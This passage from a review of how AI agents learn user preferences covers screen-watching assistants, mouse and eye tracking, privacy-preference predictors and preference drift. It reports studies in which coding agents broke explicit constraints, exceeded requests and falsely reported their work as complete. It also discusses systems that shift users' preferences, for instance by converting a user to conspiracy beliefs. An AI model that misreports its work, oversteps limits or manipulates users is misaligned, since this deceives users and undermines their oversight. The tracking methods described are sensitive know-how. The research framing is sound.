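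An agent can learn when to offer help by watching its user. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant designed to take screenshots continuously, keep notes on what the user is doing and predict when she would welcome help. Coco treats an accepted offer as a sign of good timing and a dismissed one as a sign of bad timing. If the user asks for help after Coco has stayed silent, it counts that as a missed opportunity.

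Ten people used Coco for a week, and its F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 out of 1. This score combines the share of Coco's offers that were welcome with the share of wanted help that it offered. Six of the ten received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six got at least one later. The size of the improvement is uncertain because nobody used a version that didn't adapt, and the score didn't count occasions when a user wanted help but didn't ask.

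In a separate week on one researcher's computer, Coco learned to offer help when the researcher was filling a gap in a document and to stay quiet when the researcher was working in material that was already checked. Coco needed days of screenshots to learn this rule, which few people could have written in advance.

The feedback Coco gets is about when to help, and gives it little evidence about what it may look at. Suppose Coco offers to answer an email from Ines's doctor, and Ines dismisses the offer. Coco can't tell from the dismissal whether she likes to write such replies herself or was bothered that it had read the email, so it may wrongly conclude the first.

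Shao and colleagues ran the observation, memory and learning on local hardware, so that raw screen content did not go to outside companies. This greatly reduces the risk of exposure, which may satisfy someone who mainly fears a leak, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't want a program to read her messages at all.

### What people reveal without meaning to

People know that an agent can read what they send it, but they may not realise how much it could learn from how they type. In another of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, a user asks for help with an email about a raise. The user deletes a sentence about the cost of medical treatment and pauses for 42 seconds at the line about salary. With no privacy preference set, the system keeps the draft, the deleted sentence and a record of the pause.

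*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such traces predict what somebody likes. Its dataset has 1,336 sessions in which 59 online workers asked language models questions on topics they chose. In 695 of the sessions, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. The website recorded the position of the mouse about ten times a second and, at the same rate, used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. The researchers then trained models to predict the worker's choice.

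| What the model had | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The text of the question and answers | 55% |
| Eye movements, no mouse data | 61% |
| Mouse movements, no eye data | 63% |
| Both | 64% |

Guessing would be right half the time. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. They had to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer, so the pointer followed their reading. The eye data mattered more for short answers. The mouse data did better, which is the more worrying result because a website can record the pointer without access to a camera.

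The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the sessions they later used as tests. A model with all the measurements scored 61%, so the real gain over text may be closer to five points than nine.

Either figure is weak evidence about a single choice, but an agent that works with someone every day sees many choices. If each prediction were right 64% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of 25 predictions about the same underlying preference would be right more than 90% of the time. Errors about one person probably aren't independent, so the majority would be right less often than that calculation suggests.

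Companies have a reason to collect this data, since only 1–3% of users rate a chatbot's answers. Chang and colleagues warn that their own results might encourage tracking without consent. The workers in the study had agreed to be recorded. Without such consent, tracking could reveal that someone was tempted by a business-class fare because she lingered over it before closing the page.

People who consent to data collection also don't necessarily consent to every inference a company might draw from the data. In *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who knowingly shares her sleep data without expecting the system to infer an illness. They want separate permissions for collecting a signal and for drawing each kind of inference from it. Kochar and colleagues built a simple version of this for web searches.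 Eight ordinary queries, including one about the side effects of the diabetes drug metformin, were enough to build a profile of the user's health, money and housing. When a preference against inference was set, the system returned the same search results but didn't store the profile.

### When the user controls the sources

Talebirad and colleagues propose "cooperative observation", in which the user decides which sources the agent can see, judges the help she gets, and then widens, narrows or closes the access. A change in access is cooperative if she controls it and it leaves her better off on reflection. It is extractive if access or engagement grows without that benefit, even if she keeps using the product.

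Her control puts a ceiling on what the agent can know. Let $S_t$ be her situation at time $t$, including her goals and commitments, $H_t$ everything the agent has received about her so far, and $A_t$ its action. Then

$$I(S_t; A_t) \le I(S_t; H_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one thing narrows down another. The agent chooses its action from $H_t$, so the action can't reflect anything about her that $H_t$ doesn't contain. A better model can make better use of the same history and knows more about people in general, but it can't add facts about Ines.

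An invented example shows how the ceiling works. The agent has to decide whether Ines should fly home on the evening of the meeting or the next day. The next morning she is equally likely to have nothing scheduled, a call she can take anywhere, a client meeting in Lisbon or a medical appointment in Lisbon.

| What she lets the agent see | Information about the morning | Can it always choose the right flight? | If she has a medical appointment, the probability it assigns to that |
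|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | No | 25% |
| Whether she is free or busy | 0.81 bits | No | 33% |
| A label, "must be in Lisbon" or "can be away" | 1 bit | Yes | 50% |
| The full entry | 2 bits | Yes | 100% |

The agent needs only the label, and the full entry adds only details that Ines may want to keep private. More information makes better help possible, but it improves the help only if it is relevant to the task. The label still reveals something, because "must be in Lisbon" suggests that Ines is more likely to have an appointment, and any useful answer would reveal at least a little. Somebody also has to write the labels, which is work Ines might have hoped to avoid.

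A new agent needs personal information to be useful, but people may wait for it to be useful before they share any. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to succeed repeatedly to gain access and could lose it through one serious failure. Their evidence is thin because it comes from one of the researchers, who used a prototype for six months. This person went from 9 daily logs in February to 30 in June, and connected a calendar, a list of deadlines and financial records. The researchers say that this can't show what caused the changes. It is also hard to generalise from somebody who was building the system.

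User control has another gap. Ines can give the agent access to her calendar, but it also contains information about her colleagues, who haven't agreed to that access.

### Learned preferences or explicit controls

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, argue that agents should learn what people are willing to share. People can't foresee every request for data when they set up an agent, and they stop reading privacy questions if they are asked constantly. The proposed method uses the same Bayesian update as other preference learning, with the five parameters of contextual integrity as the context. The evidence would include direct refusals and hints, such as a user phrasing questions more vaguely after the agent has used something personal. Collecting those hints requires more observation, so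 the agent again has to observe people to learn what they are willing to share.

Wu and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict a person's permission decisions from their earlier ones and from predictions based on people who had decided similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time. When it decided only the cases it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

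These numbers make the predictor look better than it is, for two reasons. First, people had allowed 69% of the requests in the data, so a program that always shared would be right 69% of the time. Second, the predictor relies on a record of the person's decisions. Without one, it was right only 66.9% of the time, though just one to four past queries raised this to 77.7%.

The data also included only decisions to "always" or "never" share. On average, people gave those answers to fewer than half of the requests. For the rest, they said yes or no but wanted the assistant to ask again next time. A predictor that decides those cases without asking overrides that stated preference.

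The full predictor would wrongly share about 5 items and needlessly withhold about 10 in 100 requests like those in the data. Ines can fix a needless refusal by supplying the item, but she can't take back a passport number that the agent has shared.

Past decisions also contain mistakes. In a study by Wu and colleagues, participants shared data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed that a task needed it. An agent that learns from those choices will interpret the misunderstanding as willingness to share.

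Predicting people's privacy choices from a personal profile instead of their past decisions works poorly. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine models predict how 1,000 real people answered questions about sharing data, given details that included each person's experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this is better than chance and not comparable with the 85.1%, but it is far too low to act on. Stated attitudes were often not the best predictor, because people who say they worry about privacy may still share a lot of data.

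An agent can also learn more cautiously. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, built a system, ARIEL, that decides only when an earlier decision implies the answer:

1. A language model ranks types of data by sensitivity, recipients by trustworthiness, and purposes by relevance and safeguards, using the person's past decisions where it can.
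2. For a new request, the system finds past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter.
3. It approves if the person allowed something at least as sensitive, and refuses if she turned down something no more sensitive. It ranks recipients and purposes in the same way.
4. If the past decisions imply nothing, or pull equally in both directions, it asks her.

By this logic, someone who gave a bank her full social security number to open an account would also give it the last four digits. The newsletter differs from the airline in both recipient and purpose, so the agent can't infer from Ines's approval of the airline whether she would approve of the newsletter, and it has to ask her.

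On one set of survey data, ARIEL raised the F1 score for correctly approving requests by 10.4 points over a language model that read the same past decisions and could also decline to answer. Each system's score excludes the requests it declined to answer. Contextual integrity also exposes a weakness in the logic. Ines gives the airline her passport number, and the ranking may well treat her travel budget as less sensitive. If so, the system would share her budget when the airline's booking form asks for it, even though a buyer should not reveal her budget to a seller.

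Kochar and colleagues take the opposite position from Zhang and colleagues, that an agent should not express privacy preferences for its user at all. It should use the minimum data the task needs, and go beyond that only as allowed by settings the user has understood and chosen. When the user isn't there to answer, it should decline. This protects people who have never thought about newsletters, and it doesn't require the agent to watch anyone. But users face more settings and questions, and Kochar and colleagues accept that badly designed controls could end up like cookie banners, which people click away without reading.

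People may not want protection at the moment of sharing. In *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), participants were more willing to let an AI agent clean up data they had already left online than to let one protect their data beforehand. This is understandable, since clean-up never interrupts what they are doing. But clean-up works badly for a passport number, which other companies may have copied by the time the agent asks for it to be deleted.

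The evidence favours minimal data use by default, with a smaller role for learned preferences. A learned preference is safest when it makes the agent share less, because the worst result is usually an unnecessary question. Before sharing more than the task needs, the agent should get Ines's explicit approval for that type of data, recipient and purpose. It should also ask once about the items that Wu and colleagues' participants disagreed on most, such as passport documents and account credentials, even when the task needs them. It needn't ask about her taste in music, which nearly all participants were willing to share.

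## What can be observed of each kind of preference

What an agent can learn about a person's preferences depends on what she can see of its behavior as well as on what she wants. When Ines opens her Munich itinerary, she sees that the agent has booked a connection through Zurich. She will probably complain, and the agent can learn from that. She doesn't see that it read her medical appointments while looking for free dates, so she can't complain about that.

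| Kind of preference | What reveals it | When the evidence appears | Can the person see a violation? | What the agent must still infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The request, past choices, reactions to drafts | Mostly before the action, some after | Usually, in the finished work | How much each attribute counts against the others |
| Limit | Stated bans, corrections, the way people have left things | Before the action if the agent looks, otherwise after a mistake | Only if she checks what else changed | Limits nobody mentioned, and how far a correction extends |
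| Process | Corrections and edits to earlier work | After earlier tasks | Partly, if the agent shows its sources and working | Whether a correction was a lasting standard, and whether it fits this task |
| Authority | Approvals, refusals, interruptions, settings | Just before or during the action | Usually for a large step such as a sent email, seldom for a small one | Whether she considered the approval, and whether she wants to be asked next time |
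| Communication | Short replies, follow-up questions, complaints about messages | During the work | Yes for a message too many, no for a warning that never came | Why she reacted as she did, and whether it was a passing mood |
| Information | Privacy settings, refusals, grants of access | Mostly before the action | Hardly ever | Whether consent to one use covers another recipient or purpose |

### When nobody complains

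After most actions the agent hears nothing and must interpret the silence. Let $v$ be the probability that the person notices a violation, and $c$ the probability that she says something about a violation she has noticed. Suppose that she always stays silent if she doesn't mind what the agent did. If she does mind, she stays silent with probability $1 - vc$. The numbers below are invented.

| | Connection through Zurich | Reading medical appointments |
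|---|---|---|
| Chance that she notices | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Chance that she complains if she notices | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance of silence if she minds | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Belief that she minds, before the silence | 50% | 50% |
| Belief that she minds, after the silence | 22% | 50% |

An agent that treats every week without complaints as approval would learn something true about the user's flight preferences and nothing about their privacy preferences, but it would grow equally confident about both. Completing tasks won't reveal the problem either, since the agents that Huang and colleagues tested finished nearly as many tasks with unclear constraints as with clear ones.

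People also have trouble noticing when a response could have suited them better. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants saw each personalised response beside an ordinary one that differed mostly in timing, style, or how much the assistant did by itself. They preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons, where indifference would give 50%. That lead is modest even with both versions on the screen, and in ordinary use Ines would see only one.

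Social media companies have far more data of this type than any agent, but most of it is weak evidence. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built simulated users from more than a million anonymised social media events. About 95% of the signals in such data are implicit, such as lingering on a post, and nearly 64% of the events were skips. A skip may mean that the person disliked the post, or that she was busy or distracted, so the researchers never inferred a preference from a single skip. They accepted a lasting preference based on implicit evidence only if at least 100 events supported it. They chose this threshold for users who averaged over 4,000 events a month, far more than an agent would see from Ines, who may book ten trips a year.

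Even with more data, behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Starace and Soule (2026) measured a related limit in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*. They had a small language model play characters in a grid world. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems, which combined a moral stance with an attitude to rules. Using over a million recorded steps, other models identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, but the best of them identified the belief system only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

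The gap arises because one action can follow from several beliefs. A character may help a stranger out of kindness, in expectation of a favour, or to gain an ally. The 98% figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because a wish for speed shows up directly in the number of steps, and the classifiers did worse on characters played by other models. But the gap is consistent with the table. Ines's bookings show that she flies direct, but her refusal to share her calendar with a hotel wouldn't show whether she objects to sharing it with anyone, distrusts that hotel, or saw no reason for the request.

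### What developers' complaints show

The largest record of people objecting to what agents do comes from programming. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. They defined misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects.

A language model read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. It proposed 29,896 episodes and supported each with quotations. A second pass rejected nearly half, leaving 16,118. In almost two in five of the rejected episodes, the model had faulted the agent for something the developer never objected to, applying its own standard of good behaviour instead of the developer's. An agent that reads its user's history could easily make the same mistake. Two experts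 checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | It turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| It misread what the developer meant | 26.95% | Asked to divide a page of results into pages, it built endless scrolling |
| It reported its own work falsely | 22.58% | It declared all ten parts of a task complete, and the feature then failed |
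| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% | A new test expected the wrong year |
| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | It said that the files named in an error message did not exist |
| It went beyond the request | 10.20% | Asked why a slide was in landscape format, it changed the format |
| It issued a command that could not run | 2.87% | It used syntax that the developer's system did not accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. Most of the harm was small. In 90.50% of episodes the developer lost only effort or trust, and the agent did hard-to-reverse damage in only 11 episodes.

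False reports matter more than their share suggests, because Ines can often learn how an agent worked, or what it left alone, only from the agent's own account. In 27.56% of the episodes with a false report, the agent had also broken a constraint, and in some of these it reported that it had met the developer's condition. Such a report removes the evidence that would have led the developer to complain.

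Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. The outcome of the other episodes is unknown, because people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works.

Silent rejection is the more serious gap. A developer who deletes the agent's change and writes her own may leave the same log as one who was satisfied. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of part of their data, which found that only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. Some of the rest disappeared in ordinary revision, but developers very likely rejected some of it without comment.

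This blind spot is also uneven, because developers tend to object aloud when an agent ignores an instruction but may simply fix a small bug themselves. Broken constraints may therefore rank first in the table partly because developers are more likely to complain about them. Broken constraints made up 49.49% of episodes when developers worked from a command line and 32.26% when they worked in a code editor, while faulty code made up 8.49% and 22.89%, respectively. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the setting itself may explain little of the difference.

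Tang and colleagues excluded preferences and values because chat logs can't reliably show them, although many of the complaints do express preferences in the ordinary sense. A developer who tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation has stated a communication preference. But Tang and colleagues count such a preference only if a developer has stated it and then objected to a violation. If a developer dislikes long summaries but never mentions it, that dislike doesn't appear in the 16,118 episodes. The shares describe what developers complained about and can't be used to estimate how many developers hold a given preference. To estimate that, researchers would need to interview developers soon after a session or track what they did with the code.

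### Approvals given without reading

An approval seems to be better evidence of what a person wants than silence, because she has to act to give it, but how much better depends on whether she read the request.

Suppose Ines approves 90% of requests without reading them and judges the rest correctly. If she wants the action, she approves it either way, so the probability of an approval is 1. If she doesn't want it, she approves it only when she hasn't read the request, with probability 0.9. An agent that starts with a belief of 50% should then have

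$$P(\text{wanted} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.53$$

Ines's approval raised the probability that she wants the action by three percentage points. A refusal would have lowered it to zero, since in this example she refuses only what she has read and doesn't want.

Repeated approvals help if Ines chooses at random which requests to read. Ten approvals of the same type of action would then raise the belief to 74%. But people may skip whole types of request. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she never reads requests of this type and a 10% chance that she reads all of them. The first approval still raises the belief to 53%, but the next nine add nothing, because someone who never reads these requests would approve them all too.

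People seem to review some types of agent work closely and not others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. How carefully a developer reviews code is therefore poor evidence of how carefully she reviews actions. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so being aware of the risk doesn't guarantee close review either.

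These are self-reports, and "often" need not mean 90%, but that figure is plausible. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught bad actions only 13.6% of the time. If someone caught bad actions at that rate and never refused a good one, their approval would raise an agent's belief that an action is good from 50% to about 54%. A developer who has turned on automatic approval, as many experienced users do, gives no evidence about individual actions.

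Even when a user reads an approval prompt carefully, her approval can be weak evidence that she wanted the command's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 reports that the paper covers.

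An agent could give more weight to approvals that show some thought. If Ines corrects a line in a draft email before approving it, she has almost certainly read the draft. The agent could also measure how long she keeps each request open, but she may also have a preference about how closely it observes her to find out what she wants.

### Direct and indirect expression

An agent can also listen to what people say instead of watching for reactions, though people often express a preference without stating it. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They created 100 synthetic users with a total of 1,300 preferences, and wrote conversations that conveyed a preference in four ways. The examples here are invented.

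| Form of expression | How Ines might express a liking for small hotels |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | "I prefer small hotels to big chains." |
| Mention in passing | She says so halfway through a conversation about packing |
| Style | "Another lobby with a waterfall. How charming." |
| Experience over several conversations | She books a chain hotel happily, later complains about the queue at its desk, and later still praises a guesthouse |

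The researchers hid these conversations among unrelated ones, then asked a question such as where the user should stay in Japan. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on whether they recognised the preference, followed it, and helped.

Scores fell as users expressed their preferences less directly. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which did best with direct statements, worse with passing mentions, and worst with the two implicit forms. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did reliably better with direct statements than with any other form. For Llama 3.3 and the larger Qwen3 model, the form made no reliable difference. Guo and colleagues suggest that some of the models hardly used preferences in free answers at all, so it mattered little how the user had expressed them.

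The models could usually interpret an indirect hint when shown the conversation that contained it. Given only that conversation and four possible answers, people chose correctly 98% of the time for hints of style and 96% for hints of experience, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 97% and 96% of the time. The same model got 56% right with no conversation, so the questions were partly guessable, but guessing can't account for scores this high. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the hint among everything else the user has said and recognizing that it is relevant.

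A small follow-up test supports this. When one model received the past messages most similar to the question, its score for recognising preferences fell from 4.45 with direct statements to 3.70 with experience over several conversations. With a memory system that extracts and stores information during conversations, the score fell only from 4.48 to 4.29. A search for "hotel in Japan" is unlikely to find a joke about a waterfall, but it can easily find a stored note that Ines dislikes grand lobbies.

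The users here were synthetic, and each hint had a definite answer. Real remarks are more ambiguous. For example, a sarcastic comment about a lobby may reflect a bad mood rather than a preference.

### When preferences change

Even good evidence of a preference becomes less reliable with time. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that Ines likes to stay near the client, and that each month there is a 3% chance that she permanently changes her mind. After a year without new evidence, the agent should be only 66% sure ($0.95 \times 0.97^{12}$). Agents that keep preferences as plain notes do not make this adjustment, because the notes stay the same as time passes.

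In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such notes go out of date. Their agents either fetched and placed objects for simulated users at home or in an office, or shopped online for them. The agents first learned each user's preferences, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences and repeated both steps. The table gives the share of test tasks that each version of the agent got right.

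| How the agent learned | Objects, before the change | Objects, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the object tasks, the agent that only asked questions ended up performing worse than one with no memory. Once it had recorded that a user liked Coke, it treated a request for her favourite drink as clear, so it stopped asking and kept bringing Coke after she had switched to Sprite. In the shopping tasks, the same method still did better than having no memory after preferences changed, so an outdated note is not always worse than none. Corrections worked well in both settings because the agent received them even when it was confident.

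Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using both. Suppose a user's preferences change at most $K$ times over $T$ tasks. An agent that never learns from the outcome of its actions has no sign of when a change happened, so its expected mistakes grow in proportion to $T$. One that updates after its first mistake following each change makes only about $K$ of them. Questions deal with a different problem, the share $\gamma$ of tasks where the agent knows that it is unsure. If each question has $m$ equally informative answers, then $k$ questions cut the chance of error on such a task to at most $m^{-k}$. With both, the expected number of mistakes is of the order of

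$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

For example, suppose there are 100 tasks, three changes of mind, and uncertainty in a fifth of the tasks. With two questions that each have three possible answers, there would be about five mistakes ($3 + 20/9$), ignoring constant factors.

The argument depends on the user noticing and correcting each wrong action. That is a reasonable assumption for a drink, but much less so for the preferences in the lower rows of the comparison table. If Ines has let her agent read her messages but has since become uneasy about it, she will see no wrong outcome to correct. For such preferences, the agent has to ask again from time to time, even when its notes seem clear.

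A correction can also have more than one explanation. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user named Kate likes Coke, but when the agent brings her one while she is sleepy, she says she prefers tea when sleepy, which adds an exception. Later she switches from tea to coffee, which replaces an old preference. An agent that confuses an exception with a replacement will either bring Kate tea when she is wide awake or keep a preference she has dropped. Jiang and colleagues also distinguish lasting interests from those tied to a trip or a purchase, which lapse when it is over.

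An agent often gets a hint that a user's preference has changed before the user corrects it. In an example from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a user who likes to discuss ideas through open questions becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The benchmark contains six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users with changes like this one. Models had to pick which of five replies would suit the user now, and one of the five often matched the old preference.

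All 25 models in the main test were less accurate when a preference had changed, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they chose wrongly, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right overall, but the low scores partly reflect the choice of questions, since the researchers kept only those that five models had answered wrongly without the history. Accuracy also depended little on how plainly users had expressed themselves, averaging 27.9% with explicit wording and 26.4% with implicit wording on one set of questions.

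In a smaller test of 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively. The models had the evidence but did not infer the change from it. People usually did infer it when given the old preference and the conversation about the event, with a majority of three annotators picking the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions.

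Still, an agent should not assume that every new job changes a user's preferences. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of these events shifted between two and five of the six ratings by at least three points on a seven-point scale. In the benchmark, 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. A model that keeps using the old preference is therefore wrong more often in the benchmark than it would be with real users. If Ines mentions a promotion, the agent has good reason to ask whether she still wants the cheapest fare, but it should not start booking business class on that basis alone.

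### When the agent causes the change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models preference changes that come from the AI system rather than from the user's own life. It writes the reward function as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's current state of mind, and lets the system's actions affect both $\theta$ and the outside world.

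In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob wants never to see them and would give the first one a reward of −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who gives each further one a reward of +100. Showing him one at each of three steps yields a total of +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's rewards as he gives them will convert him. His later ratings are sincere, but they aren't evidence that the system was right to convert him, because the conversion produced them.

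The same problem weakens approvals in ordinary cases. Suppose an agent wants to know whether Ines would have liked a certain hotel without its encouragement. If the agent has stayed neutral, she approves the hotel with probability 0.9 if she would have liked it and 0.2 if she wouldn't, so her approval raises the agent's belief that she would have liked it from 50% to 82%. If the agent has praised the hotel first, and this raises her probability of approving a hotel she wouldn't have liked from 0.2 to 0.8, the same approval raises the belief only to 53%, which makes it about as uninformative as an approval she gave without reading.

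Experiments suggest that this type of influence is real and hard to detect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence, but for some people it also drew on their personal context. Of those people, 59.2% reconsidered their decision, compared with 35.0% of the others. The two groups' ratings of the adviser did not measurably differ on any of seven measures, including trust and answer quality. The people whose context was used did report feeling more influenced, so a developer would learn more by asking users about influence directly than by asking whether they were satisfied.

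Random assignment makes it easier to separate the effect from what people already wanted. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had chosen it at first. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from other people, but only when the conversations were personal. Emotional support is very different from tasks such as booking flights, and some participants may have learned that the AI was better than they had feared. Even so, a company that looked only at repeat use would miss that its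 product had helped create the preference it observed.

An agent can have this effect without recommending anything. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research reporting that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preference was weak to begin with. If Ines has no view on two airlines and the agent makes her pick one, she may come to like the one she picked. That booking and her next three with the same airline would then look like four independent signs of loyalty, even though they all stem from one arbitrary choice.

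An agent should therefore record how each piece of evidence arose. It should give the most weight to choices Ines made before it advised her, and much less to her approval of its own recommendation. This helps it avoid mistaking its own influence for confirmation, but it doesn't settle which of her preferences the agent should serve. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. Both requests are clear and sincere. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for handling such conflicts, such as always following the initial preference or always following the current one. Each rule either rewarded the system for influence that people may not want or made it so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations.
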